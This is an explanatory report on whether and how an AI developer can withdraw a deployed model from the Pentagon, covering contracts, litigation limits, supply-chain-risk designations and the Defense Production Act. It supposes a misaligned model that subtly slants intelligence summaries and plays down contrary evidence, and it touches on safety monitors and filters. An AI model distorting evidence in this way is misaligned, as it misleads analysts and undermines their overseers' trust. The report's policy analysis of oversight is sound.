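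### Agreements outside the standard rules

The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, a contract that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress allows these agreements for research and prototypes under 10 U.S.C. §§ 4021 and 4022, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. The standard termination and disputes clauses apply only if both sides agree to include them. Anthropic described its July 2025 award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as a prototype agreement of this kind.

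A supplier can ask for the right to end its agreement. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds much of the Pentagon's experimental technology, has published a model agreement that either side may end, after consultation and written notice, if it reasonably concludes that the project won't produce results worth the cost. That clause is about wasted money, but it shows that the Pentagon can accept a supplier's judgment as grounds for ending an agreement.

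The terms a developer gets depend on its bargaining power. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon still refused to accept Anthropic's two remaining limits. The Pentagon has since made agreements with several other developers, so it can more easily refuse an exit clause. A successful prototype may also lead to an ordinary production contract under the FAR, and the developer would then have to negotiate its exit right again.

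Even a generous exit right may only end the project. The government could keep using the model the developer has already delivered unless the agreement also ends its permission to do so.

### The terms for classified networks

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department of War contract for AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had already been pressing Anthropic to accept the same term, which the two sides called "all lawful uses," in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform.

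A serious argument for the provision is that a commander shouldn't have to study each company's policy, or phone its executives, to find out whether a lawful operation can go ahead. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

The provision also makes a right to terminate for breach much less useful. If the contract allows every lawful use, the developer can complain of misuse only when the government has broken the law or another term of the contract. On a classified network, the developer might never learn of such a breach, and if it did, it would probably be from the press.

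OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It kept limits similar to Anthropic's but described a different way of enforcing them. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it retains "full discretion over our safety stack," meaning the filters and other protections around the model. OpenAI also said it could terminate the agreement if the government violated its terms, as with any contract.

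| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Mass surveillance of Americans; autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions |
| How the government gets the model | Anthropic hands over a copy | OpenAI provides it through the cloud |
| Safety controls on the classified network | A monitor that can't intervene and whose scores Anthropic can't see | A set of protections that OpenAI controls |
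| Developer's staff | No access to the deployed model | Cleared staff "in the loop" |
| If the government breaks the terms | Anthropic has a contractual complaint but can't enforce the limits technically | OpenAI may terminate |

OpenAI's comparison with "any contract" is too simple. In an ordinary business deal, a serious breach by one side usually frees the other to leave, but a company working under the FAR's standard terms may have to keep performing while it disputes the breach. OpenAI's right might be stronger if it negotiated a specific termination clause or used an other transaction agreement, but it published only excerpts of the agreement.

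OpenAI's control over the safety filters may matter more. If "full discretion" means what it seems to mean, OpenAI could respond to a newly discovered flaw by tightening the filters, without ending the contract or asking the Pentagon to accept a new model. Tighter filters could work for a model that sometimes gave dangerous instructions, but they would have trouble catching a subtly slanted summary. And if OpenAI set the filters to block every request, the Pentagon would surely call it a suspension of service, whatever discretion the contract gave OpenAI over their design.

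Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language." Anthropic's experience with its usage policy supports her claim. But because OpenAI provides its model as a cloud service, it may be able to stop the model, and so it needs a contract that allows it to. A model delivered as a file does not create this legal problem.

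Less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Urwin reports that both companies, like OpenAI, agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. Hegseth's instruction covers every contract for AI services, so their classified agreements presumably allow all lawful uses as well. Allowing all lawful uses still wouldn't settle whether either company could withdraw a version it found unsafe.

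### A breach by the government and a fault in the model

Suppose an intelligence agency uses Claude to summarize reports about a foreign army, and Anthropic then finds that the version it delivered plays down evidence that contradicts an analyst's first guess. Every summary may be misleading, but Anthropic can't terminate for breach, because the agency has paid its bills and Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

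If an agency used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, it would break the usage policy, and a right to terminate for breach would apply. The agency's conduct would trigger that right, regardless of how well the model worked.

Anthropic based its limits partly on reliability. The policy covered uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready," and Dario Amodei told the Pentagon in a January email that the proposed guardrails came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. But the company had to identify that weakness beforehand and prohibit that use, so the limits wouldn't cover a hidden flaw that affects ordinary summaries.

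A developer could argue that an agency breaks the agreement by continuing to use a model after a credible warning. The argument might succeed if the contract required the agency to follow the developer's safety notices or keep the model within tested limits. Without such a term, the argument is weak. The agency would reply that it had accepted the risk, as its authorizing official is entitled to do, and that "all lawful uses" includes using an imperfect model.

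The developer might also claim that the flaw excuses it from performing. The FAR's commercial terms excuse a supplier only for events beyond its reasonable control and without its fault or negligence, such as floods, strikes and acts of the government. A flaw from the developer's own training would be hard to fit into that list, even if nobody could have predicted it.

A useful withdrawal right would therefore have to depend on the model's condition. It might take effect when the developer has evidence of misalignment of a kind specified in the contract, whether or not the government has done anything wrong. The Pentagon would reasonably worry that a company could use such a right to stop an operation it disliked and claim a technical reason. That is a good reason for outside review of the evidence, but it doesn't make a right to terminate for breach any more useful when the problem is a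 flaw in the model.

### Refusing to deliver

A developer is in its strongest position before it hands over the model, because it has the only copy and an agency cannot run the model without one. If the developer has not yet signed a contract, it has no contractual duty to deliver the model and can decline to sell it.

If the developer refuses to supply the model after signing, the government can terminate the contract for cause, without a cure notice if the delivery is late, and pursue other remedies, such as recovering the extra cost of buying elsewhere. The developer's losses would be serious, but they would mostly be money and future business. Those are easier to bear than responsibility for a dangerous model that the developer can no longer access.

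The standard terms give the developer a defensible reason to withhold a new version. Under the Department of Energy's text, a supplier may offer the government only items that meet the contract's requirements. If the contract calls for a reliable analytical tool and the developer knows that the new version distorts evidence, it should not deliver that version. The developer may still be late and have to pay for the delay, but it can say that it is trying to meet the contract. That is much easier to defend than cutting off a model that an agency already uses.

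A developer also has some leverage because agencies want newer models and can't make them by editing the old file. The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's future models even though it had publicly called the company a security risk. After the February ban, it kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

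This leverage let Anthropic refuse new terms allowing all lawful uses, even though the Pentagon already had copies of Claude. The refusal didn't stop those copies from working, and Claude remained in use for months. Hegseth responded to the refusal by carrying out his threat to exclude the company. In April, industry groups led by TechNet complained in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the government had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

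Withholding the next version is a worse option when the deployed model is misaligned, because the next version may contain the fix and holding it back would keep the faulty model in use for longer. The developer might offer the replacement on condition that the agency deletes the old copy. But if the contract already promises updates without that condition, the agency can reject the condition and demand delivery. The developer would then have to either break the contract or hand over the replacement with no assurance that anyone will turn off the old model.

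## Whether a developer can get a court to order removal

If Anthropic ended an intelligence agency's license because of a flaw in Claude and the agency kept running its copy, Anthropic could probably win some money in court. It would be very unlikely to get an order making the agency turn the model off, because no current law clearly requires the agency to do so.

Part of the problem is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress has consented to many kinds of lawsuit, but it often limits the winner to money. It also assigns different claims to different courts, so a company with a sound claim can lose by filing it in the wrong court.

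### A claim for breach of contract

A developer with a direct contract would normally start by sending the contracting officer a written claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers most federal purchases. If the claim exceeds $100,000, the developer must also certify that the claim is accurate and made in good faith. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. A developer that supplied its model through Palantir would have to persuade Palantir to bring the claim.

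The Tucker Act, 28 U.S.C. § 1491, gives the Court of Federal Claims its power over contract cases. The court can award damages but has no general authority to issue injunctions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims* explains that the court also cannot order specific performance, which means making a party do what it promised, in a standard contract case. If a license required the agency to delete its copy and the agency refused, the judge would calculate what the refusal had cost the developer, which might be no more than a few extra months of license fees.

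The court has some other powers, but they would be of little help to a developer. Congress amended the Tucker Act in 1982 to let the court add certain orders to a money judgment, according to a legal text that the National Indian Law Library reproduces. These orders mostly put people back in government jobs or correct their records. The court can also block an unlawful purchase when a disappointed bidder protests. But in *Percipient.ai v. United States*, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, ruled against a company that had hoped to supply its computer vision system as a subcontractor. Crowell & Moring's *Govt Contracts Cases to Watch in 2026* explains that Percipient had no right to challenge the purchase because it had never bid. A developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor could meet the same objection, and a bid protest concerns the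 purchase of a product, not an agency's continued use of one it already has.

A declaration is probably the most useful thing a developer could get from this court. The Tucker Act lets the court decide some disputes that aren't about money, including those over rights in intangible property, once the contracting officer has ruled on them. A declaration that the license had ended would not order anyone to stop the endpoint, but it would put pressure on the agency, because its lawyers would have to explain why it was still using software it had no permission to use.

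### When a claim is really about a contract

Federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts, can issue injunctions. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people sue there over unlawful agency action if they want something other than money damages. A developer would much prefer to be in district court, but it can't get there just by leaving the word "contract" out of its complaint. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Spectrum Leasing Corporation v. United States of America* (1985) that companies may not use the APA to get around the limits of the Tucker Act.

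The usual test comes from a dispute between the Coast Guard and Megapulse, which made its radio navigation transmitters. In 1979 the Coast Guard decided to show Megapulse's technical drawings to rival bidders without restricting how the bidders could use them. Megapulse sued to protect six drawings out of about 4,000 documents. The government argued that only the court for contract claims could hear the case, because Megapulse had handed over the drawings under a contract.

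In *Megapulse, Inc. v. Lewis* (1982), Judge Wilkey rejected that argument for the D.C. Circuit. He wrote that whether a claim is "at its essence" contractual depends on the source of the right the plaintiff relies on and the type of relief it seeks. Megapulse relied on the Trade Secrets Act and on its ownership of technology it said it had developed before its first contract, and it asked for no money. The district court could therefore hear the case, even though it might have to read the contracts to decide it.

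The government also argued that an injunction would amount to specific performance. Wilkey accepted that courts can't order specific performance against the government. But he pointed out that under the government's reasoning, an agency could escape any statute by promising in a contract to obey it, because every injunction to enforce the statute would also enforce the contract.

A developer whose license has ended would have trouble passing this test. It objects that the license no longer allows the agency to use the model, so its right seems to come from the license. The developer could reply that it trained the model before signing anything and that the weights are its property. That argument would be much stronger if the agency tried to give the weights to another company. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. A district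 court could block the disclosure, as in *Megapulse*, but the agency's own copy would keep running.

In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to bring contract-like claims in district courts. In *Department of Education v. California*, a district judge had ordered the department to keep paying teacher-training grants it had canceled. The justices voted 5–4 to suspend that order, because the government's consent to APA lawsuits does not cover orders "to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money."

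Four months later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court split a similar case in two. Researchers who had lost grants probably had to challenge the cancellations in the Court of Federal Claims, but a district court could still review the internal guidance behind them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided both halves, acknowledged that plaintiffs might need two lawsuits. They might have to bring them one after the other, because 28 U.S.C. § 1500 stops the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while another court has one based on substantially the same facts. Two lawsuits would take too long for a developer worried about a model that is already misleading analysts.

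Both were emergency orders about money, so a developer asking for deletion could reasonably argue that they don't apply to its request, but lower courts may not accept that argument. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *District court erred when it ordered restoration of government grants* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held that grant recipients' claims were contractual, even though the recipients asked for forward-looking orders and alleged violations of statutes and the Constitution. However, those recipients wanted their funding back, which is closer to a claim for payment than a request to delete a file is.

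The law is still unsettled. On February 24, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit heard arguments in a related case about environmental grants, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Jurisdictional Puzzles Plague Cases About Grants*. In July, the same court told a district judge in another grant case to leave the Tucker Act question "for another day" if the dispute was already moot, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026).

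A developer with no direct contract with the agency may find it easier to stay in district court. The D.C. Circuit (2022) allowed a lawsuit against GSA by Crowley, a transportation company, to go ahead because it held that the claim was not contractual. Crowley's contract was with a military command, not GSA, and it alleged that GSA had violated statutes. Anthropic could make the same argument about an agency that gets Claude from Palantir. But it would still need to show that the agency had violated a legal right outside of contract, most obviously copyright.

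### Copyright and patents lead to compensation

When a private company keeps using software after its license ends, the owner can ask a judge to order it to stop. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, the owner can't get that order against the government. A patent owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government uses an invention without permission, and a copyright owner can sue only for compensation. This is much like the government's power to take land for a road and pay the landowner for it.

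Suing Amazon or Palantir instead wouldn't avoid this, because the copyright rule also covers contractors and subcontractors that act for the government with its "authorization or consent," according to the text in PocketLaw's *Section 1498 Patent and copyright cases*. The patent rule is similar. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit held that AeroVironment was immune from a patent lawsuit over Ingenuity, the small helicopter it helped develop for NASA to fly on Mars, and over a copy that stayed on Earth, according to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026).

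A contractor that kept a model for its own business would not have this protection, so the developer could seek an injunction against it in an ordinary court. But an agency that wants a model to keep running has good reason to authorize its contractors to use it.

Compensation under § 1498 isn't guaranteed either. The section excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, according to the text on FindLaw, so the developer might have no claim under it for a copy the military made on a server at an overseas base. Copyright also may not protect a model's weights, because it requires a human author and a training program sets the individual numbers. The ordinary software that loads and runs the model is more likely to be protected.

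### What the Navy paid Bitmanagement

Bitmanagement, a German company, made BS Contact Geo, software for viewing three-dimensional graphics. The Navy used it so staff could explore virtual versions of naval bases. According to WilmerHale, the law firm that represented Bitmanagement, the Navy had bought only 119 licenses, each for one computer.

In 2012 the two sides switched to a floating license. The Navy could install BS Contact Geo on any number of computers, but only 20 people could use it at once. A separate program, Flexera, was supposed to count the users and block anyone above the limit. From 2013 the Navy installed BS Contact Geo across its network, eventually making 429,567 copies, and Flexera did not enforce the limit.

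Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the government in 2019, finding that the company had implicitly allowed the copying. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that Bitmanagement had given permission, but held that the permission was conditional on the Navy using Flexera. The Navy had not met that condition, so its copying was infringement. If the court had treated the Flexera requirement as an ordinary promise, Bitmanagement would have had only a contract claim.

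The parties then disputed the price. Judge Stark (2025), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, explained that the court imagines a negotiation just as the infringement starts and estimates what license the two sides would have agreed on. Bitmanagement wanted payment for every copy, but the trial judge found that the parties would have based the price mainly on how many people used the program.

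| | Bitmanagement's claim | Court's award |
|---|---|---|
| Copies or users counted | 429,567 copies | 597 additional named users, plus 100 floating licenses |
| Price | $200 per copy | $200 per named user; $350 per floating license |
| Total | $85,913,400 | $154,400 |

The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued. The company received less than 0.2 percent of what it had asked for, plus compensation for the delay. Under § 1498, no court could have ordered the Navy to uninstall the software.

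If the developer of a misaligned model had warned the agency about a serious flaw before ending the license, the agency could argue under this method that it would have paid very little to keep using the model. A more serious flaw could therefore reduce the developer's award. The award would also cover only the agency's use of the model and would not address the danger that led the developer to sue.

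A later case is closer to the situation on a classified network because the developer couldn't monitor its software on the government's networks. In 2013, 4DD licensed a program called TETRA to the Department of Defense to connect medical databases. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, Judge Hughes (2026) recounts that the program had built-in tools for detecting unauthorized copies, but using them would have created security risks on those networks. The government was therefore responsible for checking its own compliance. Its lead contractor made thousands of copies that the license didn't allow.

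4DD complained, and the two sides agreed to settle for about $1.7 million for the extra copies they knew about. During those talks, a government official ordered every copy at a military test center deleted, and the settlement never accounted for those copies. The Court of Federal Claims later imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroyed evidence. A developer might want an agency to delete a dangerous model, but the deletion could make it harder to prove how widely the agency had used it.

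4DD asked for more than $5 billion and won about $12.7 million. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit sent the award back for recalculation, partly because the trial judge had counted the government's later, unforeseeable cancellation of the project against 4DD. The court also ruled that § 1498 doesn't allow extra damages for willful infringement, so an agency that knowingly keeps using software after its license ends pays only compensation. The law firm Wiley warned software companies in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that the government is often well placed to win the imagined negotiation. 4DD asked the full court to rehear the case (Lyskawa, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, 2026).

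### Asking a court to make the agency act

A developer could drop its ownership claims and argue that the agency is breaking the law by leaving a dangerous model running. The Administrative Procedure Act allows a district court to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The developer would first have to show that the agency's failure to act harms the company itself. A general fear for national security would not be enough, but damage to the company's reputation or business might be.

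The developer would then have to identify a specific duty that the law imposes on the agency. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a "discrete" action that the law requires an agency to take, and this law set a goal but left the bureau to decide how to reach it.

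The rules for classified systems also don't impose a specific duty to remove a model. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information in proportion to the risk, but not to stop using a particular model. The Pentagon's rules let an authorizing official revoke a system's authorization but leave that decision to the official. The Pentagon's principle that AI be "governable" doesn't create a specific duty either.

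The developer would have a better case if the agency kept running the model after its authorization expired or an official revoked it. The Pentagon's ban on operating systems without a current authorization is fairly definite. But it comes from an internal instruction, and a judge might decide the department never meant outsiders to enforce it. The developer might also never find out that the authorization had ended.

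If the official renewed the authorization despite the developer's warning, the developer could challenge the renewal as arbitrary. The government would answer that the law commits such decisions to the agency's discretion, which puts them beyond review under the APA. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has given them a standard to apply. Renewing an authorization is more of a positive act than declining to enforce, so the comparison is imperfect. Even if the developer won, the judge would probably send the decision back to the official, who could renew the authorization again with a better explanation.

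The APA also excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war." The statute doesn't define "time of war," so it is arguable whether the exclusion covers a conflict that Congress never declared. The exclusion would most easily cover a commander using Claude to help choose targets during combat. It would be much harder to apply to an official in Washington who let an office there keep using Claude for routine summaries.

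The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991). During the Gulf War, a soldier challenged a rule that let the military give troops unapproved drugs without their consent. The court was willing to review the rule because it was a Food and Drug Administration regulation and not a commander's order in battle, but it upheld the rule.

### Secret evidence and military judgment

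The government can also withhold evidence the court needs. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department formally objects to disclosing information that could harm national security. If the judge agrees there is a reasonable danger of harm, the information stays out of the case, even if one side can't win without it.

The need to protect military secrets can prevent courts from resolving a contract dispute, as it did in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft, for $4.8 billion. The project fell behind schedule, and in 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies said the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, and they claimed about $1.2 billion. After two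 decades of litigation, the Supreme Court unanimously held that no court could decide who was right without exposing military secrets. It left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, so neither had to pay the other.

Leaving both sides where they were was a fairly even result in a dispute about money, but if a court did the same in a dispute over a running model, the agency would get everything it wanted because the model would keep running.

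The developer could still present some evidence despite the privilege. Anthropic can test its own copy of a model and could describe a flaw in open court, as long as the work contained nothing classified. But it would also need to show that the agency was still using that version, and perhaps for what purpose. Those are the facts the government would be most likely to protect. The Pentagon has revealed quite a lot about its use of Claude in public statements and in Anthropic's lawsuits, which challenged the company's exclusion and did not ask for a model's removal. An intelligence agency, by contrast, might not even confirm that it has the model.

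Even if the developer gets past these obstacles, it would still have to persuade the judge that the benefits of a shutdown outweigh the harm to military operations, and judges are reluctant to second-guess commanders about that harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a lower court had ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar during training exercises whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction, even assuming the sonar might do irreparable harm. The majority thought the lower courts had given too little weight to senior officers' testimony that the restriction would make the training less realistic.

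Unlike sonar, a misaligned model may be harming the military itself, so a developer could argue that stopping it would protect the mission. That argument could be persuasive if the model had just sent an agent into the wrong network. But if a general testified that analysts checked every summary and still found the model useful, many judges would hesitate to overrule the general on the word of a software company.

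### What would let a court order a shutdown

Congress could strengthen a developer's case by giving agencies a definite duty. A statute might require an agency to suspend a model within 72 hours of a certified warning from its developer, unless the agency's head signed a waiver. That would be the kind of specific action the Supreme Court required in *Norton*. Under the reasoning in *Megapulse*, a district court could enforce the statute even if the agency's contract contained the same promise. The judge might need little classified information to decide the case, since the main questions would be when the warning arrived, whether the agency's head had signed a waiver and whether the model had stopped.

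The statute's effect would depend heavily on its wording. If it only required the agency to "consider" the warning, a court could order the agency to consider it but couldn't dictate the decision. A law that excluded national security systems would change nothing for classified models. Congress would also do well to give developers an explicit right to sue, to avoid a dispute over whether they can.

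A clause in the developer's contract with the agency would help less. It could make the agency's duty to delete the model clear, so that a breach would be easier to prove. It might also set a daily charge for late removal, which would give the agency a reason to hurry. But the Court of Federal Claims still can't order the agency to delete the model unless Congress consents to specific performance.

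A clause in the developer's contract with a private prime contractor could go further, because ordinary courts can order one company to keep its promise to another. If Palantir had agreed to disable a version of Claude when Anthropic declared it unsafe, Anthropic could ask a judge to order the shutdown. The government would almost certainly join the case to object, and the judge would have to consider how the shutdown would affect government operations. Even if Anthropic won, the order would bind Palantir but not the agency, which could keep running the model if it had its own copy and staff to operate it.

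## How the government can exclude a developer or compel it to keep supplying

A developer can do very little to make an agency stop using its model, but the government has strong powers over a developer that restricts or withdraws one. It can designate the company a supply chain risk and exclude its products from government work. It may also be able to order the company to keep supplying them under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both in February 2026, then designated it a supply chain risk.

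### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes that look very similar. According to Lawfare, a website about national security law, Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to compromise the Pentagon's classified networks. Congress passed the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in 2018 for agencies across the government.

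| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
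| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency head may postpone in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier, but it does require more internal checks. The under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk, and the department's acquisition chief and chief information officer must jointly recommend action. The Secretary then makes the written findings and notifies Congress. Under § 4713, an agency's own acquisition and information chiefs make the recommendation, and the supplier can normally argue against it before the agency head decides.

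Section 3252 also bars courts from reviewing an action if the government limits what it discloses about the decision. Lawfare argued that the bar might apply only to the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had several other ways to get into court. Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation despite the bar.

### Why Judge Lin rejected the first designation

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. The statute covers an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. According to National Law Review's summary of her decision, a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith doesn't fit that description.

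The Pentagon's behavior made it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, while Anthropic's usage limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency had vetted the company for 18 months and then given it a Top Secret facility clearance. In its records, the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and expressed no worry that the model was unsafe or compromised.

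After dropping its claim about remote access, the government still argued that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin treated that complaint as evidence against the government. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment. She also held that the government should have let the company respond before imposing the penalties, because nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping that step.

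The department admitted making procedural errors, and Lin found that they weren't harmless. Chambers, a publisher of legal directories, reported that the record suggested officials had produced the risk assessment only after Hegseth announced the result. The assessment also seems to have come from the wrong official. Procurement rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, was the under secretary for research and engineering.

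Hegseth had also told every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Lin held that no statute gave him that power. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she set aside both that order and the § 3252 designation, barred the government from enforcing its directives, and refused to delay her ruling for even seven days.

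### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation

On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the § 4713 designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. Katsas's majority opinion depends heavily on the word "manipulate."

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" covers only hostile or underhanded acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce." The majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the supplier's motive does not matter. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty," not merely a risk.

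The two rulings therefore don't conflict on what the statutes mean. The majority agreed that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and that words like "adversary" and "subvert" in § 3252 suggest a bad motive, but held that § 4713 doesn't require one.

The majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about Anthropic's restrictions. It noted that they had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and it cited the disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, the Pentagon reasonably feared that a "critical defense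 system" using Claude might "fail to engage."

The evidence that Claude would fail in combat was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the majority relied on, which appear to include the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the court only had to decide whether Hegseth had enough support for thinking Claude might fail, which is much easier for the government to show than that Claude would fail.

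Anthropic also said the Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, without designating it a national security threat. It had presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled business. The majority doubted that the designation did extra harm, and noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

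The two courts disagreed more directly on the constitutional claims. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Both cited the Pentagon's willingness to do business with Anthropic. Lin said the Pentagon's pursuit of a contract right after the ban showed that it didn't really fear sabotage, but the majority said years of cooperation while Anthropic campaigned for AI safety showed that the company's opinions weren't the reason for the ban.

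The majority was also satisfied with the procedure. Hegseth made his determination on March 3 and the department told Anthropic the next day, so the company could respond only afterward. The docket of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit shows that by June 4 Anthropic had received the department's decision on its request for reconsideration. The designation remained in place.

### Henderson's dissent

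Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" so broadly that the words around it no longer mattered. Courts usually read a catch-all term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, Henderson would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts.

The majority answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition. The first use describes what someone does to a product, and the second describes the effect, alongside "surveil," "deny" and "disrupt." A supplier can deny access for innocent reasons, so the second list gives the majority some support. Henderson's reading seems closer to why Congress passed the law. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

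Lawyers for contractors have similar worries. National Law Review warned that the government could treat a software company as a supply chain risk merely because it can send out updates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

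### What has happened since the rulings

On November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's October request for a rehearing. The full D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it by November 20. If the court agrees to rehear the case, more judges will decide whether to adopt Henderson's reading. The designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

The government appealed Lin's temporary injunction of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled and told the government to file a motion within 21 days of that ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the appeal as still open in October. To challenge Lin's final judgment of August 27, the government had to file a separate appeal within 60 days. The Clearinghouse's summary, updated on October 19, mentions no such appeal, but the government had a week left to file one.

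Even if Lin's judgment stands, it doesn't help Anthropic much with the Pentagon, because the two designations overlap and the government needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude from defense work.

### What the Defense Production Act can require

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require a company to accept orders that the President considers necessary for national defense, and to fill them before any others (50 U.S.C. § 4511). The Pentagon routinely uses this power by putting priority ratings on its contracts. A manufacturer with a rated order for missile parts must make them before filling its commercial orders, even if those came first.

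The Act covers services as well as goods. A priority order could require Anthropic to deliver the next version of Claude Gov to the Pentagon before other customers got theirs, or to answer the Pentagon's support requests first. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government could also ask a court for an injunction requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude.

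The Act's powers are limited. It excludes employment contracts, so the government can give orders to Anthropic but can't force its researchers to stay. The Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, so the government couldn't use it to seize Anthropic's original weights or training code. Congress also has to renew most of the Act, including the priority power, every few years.

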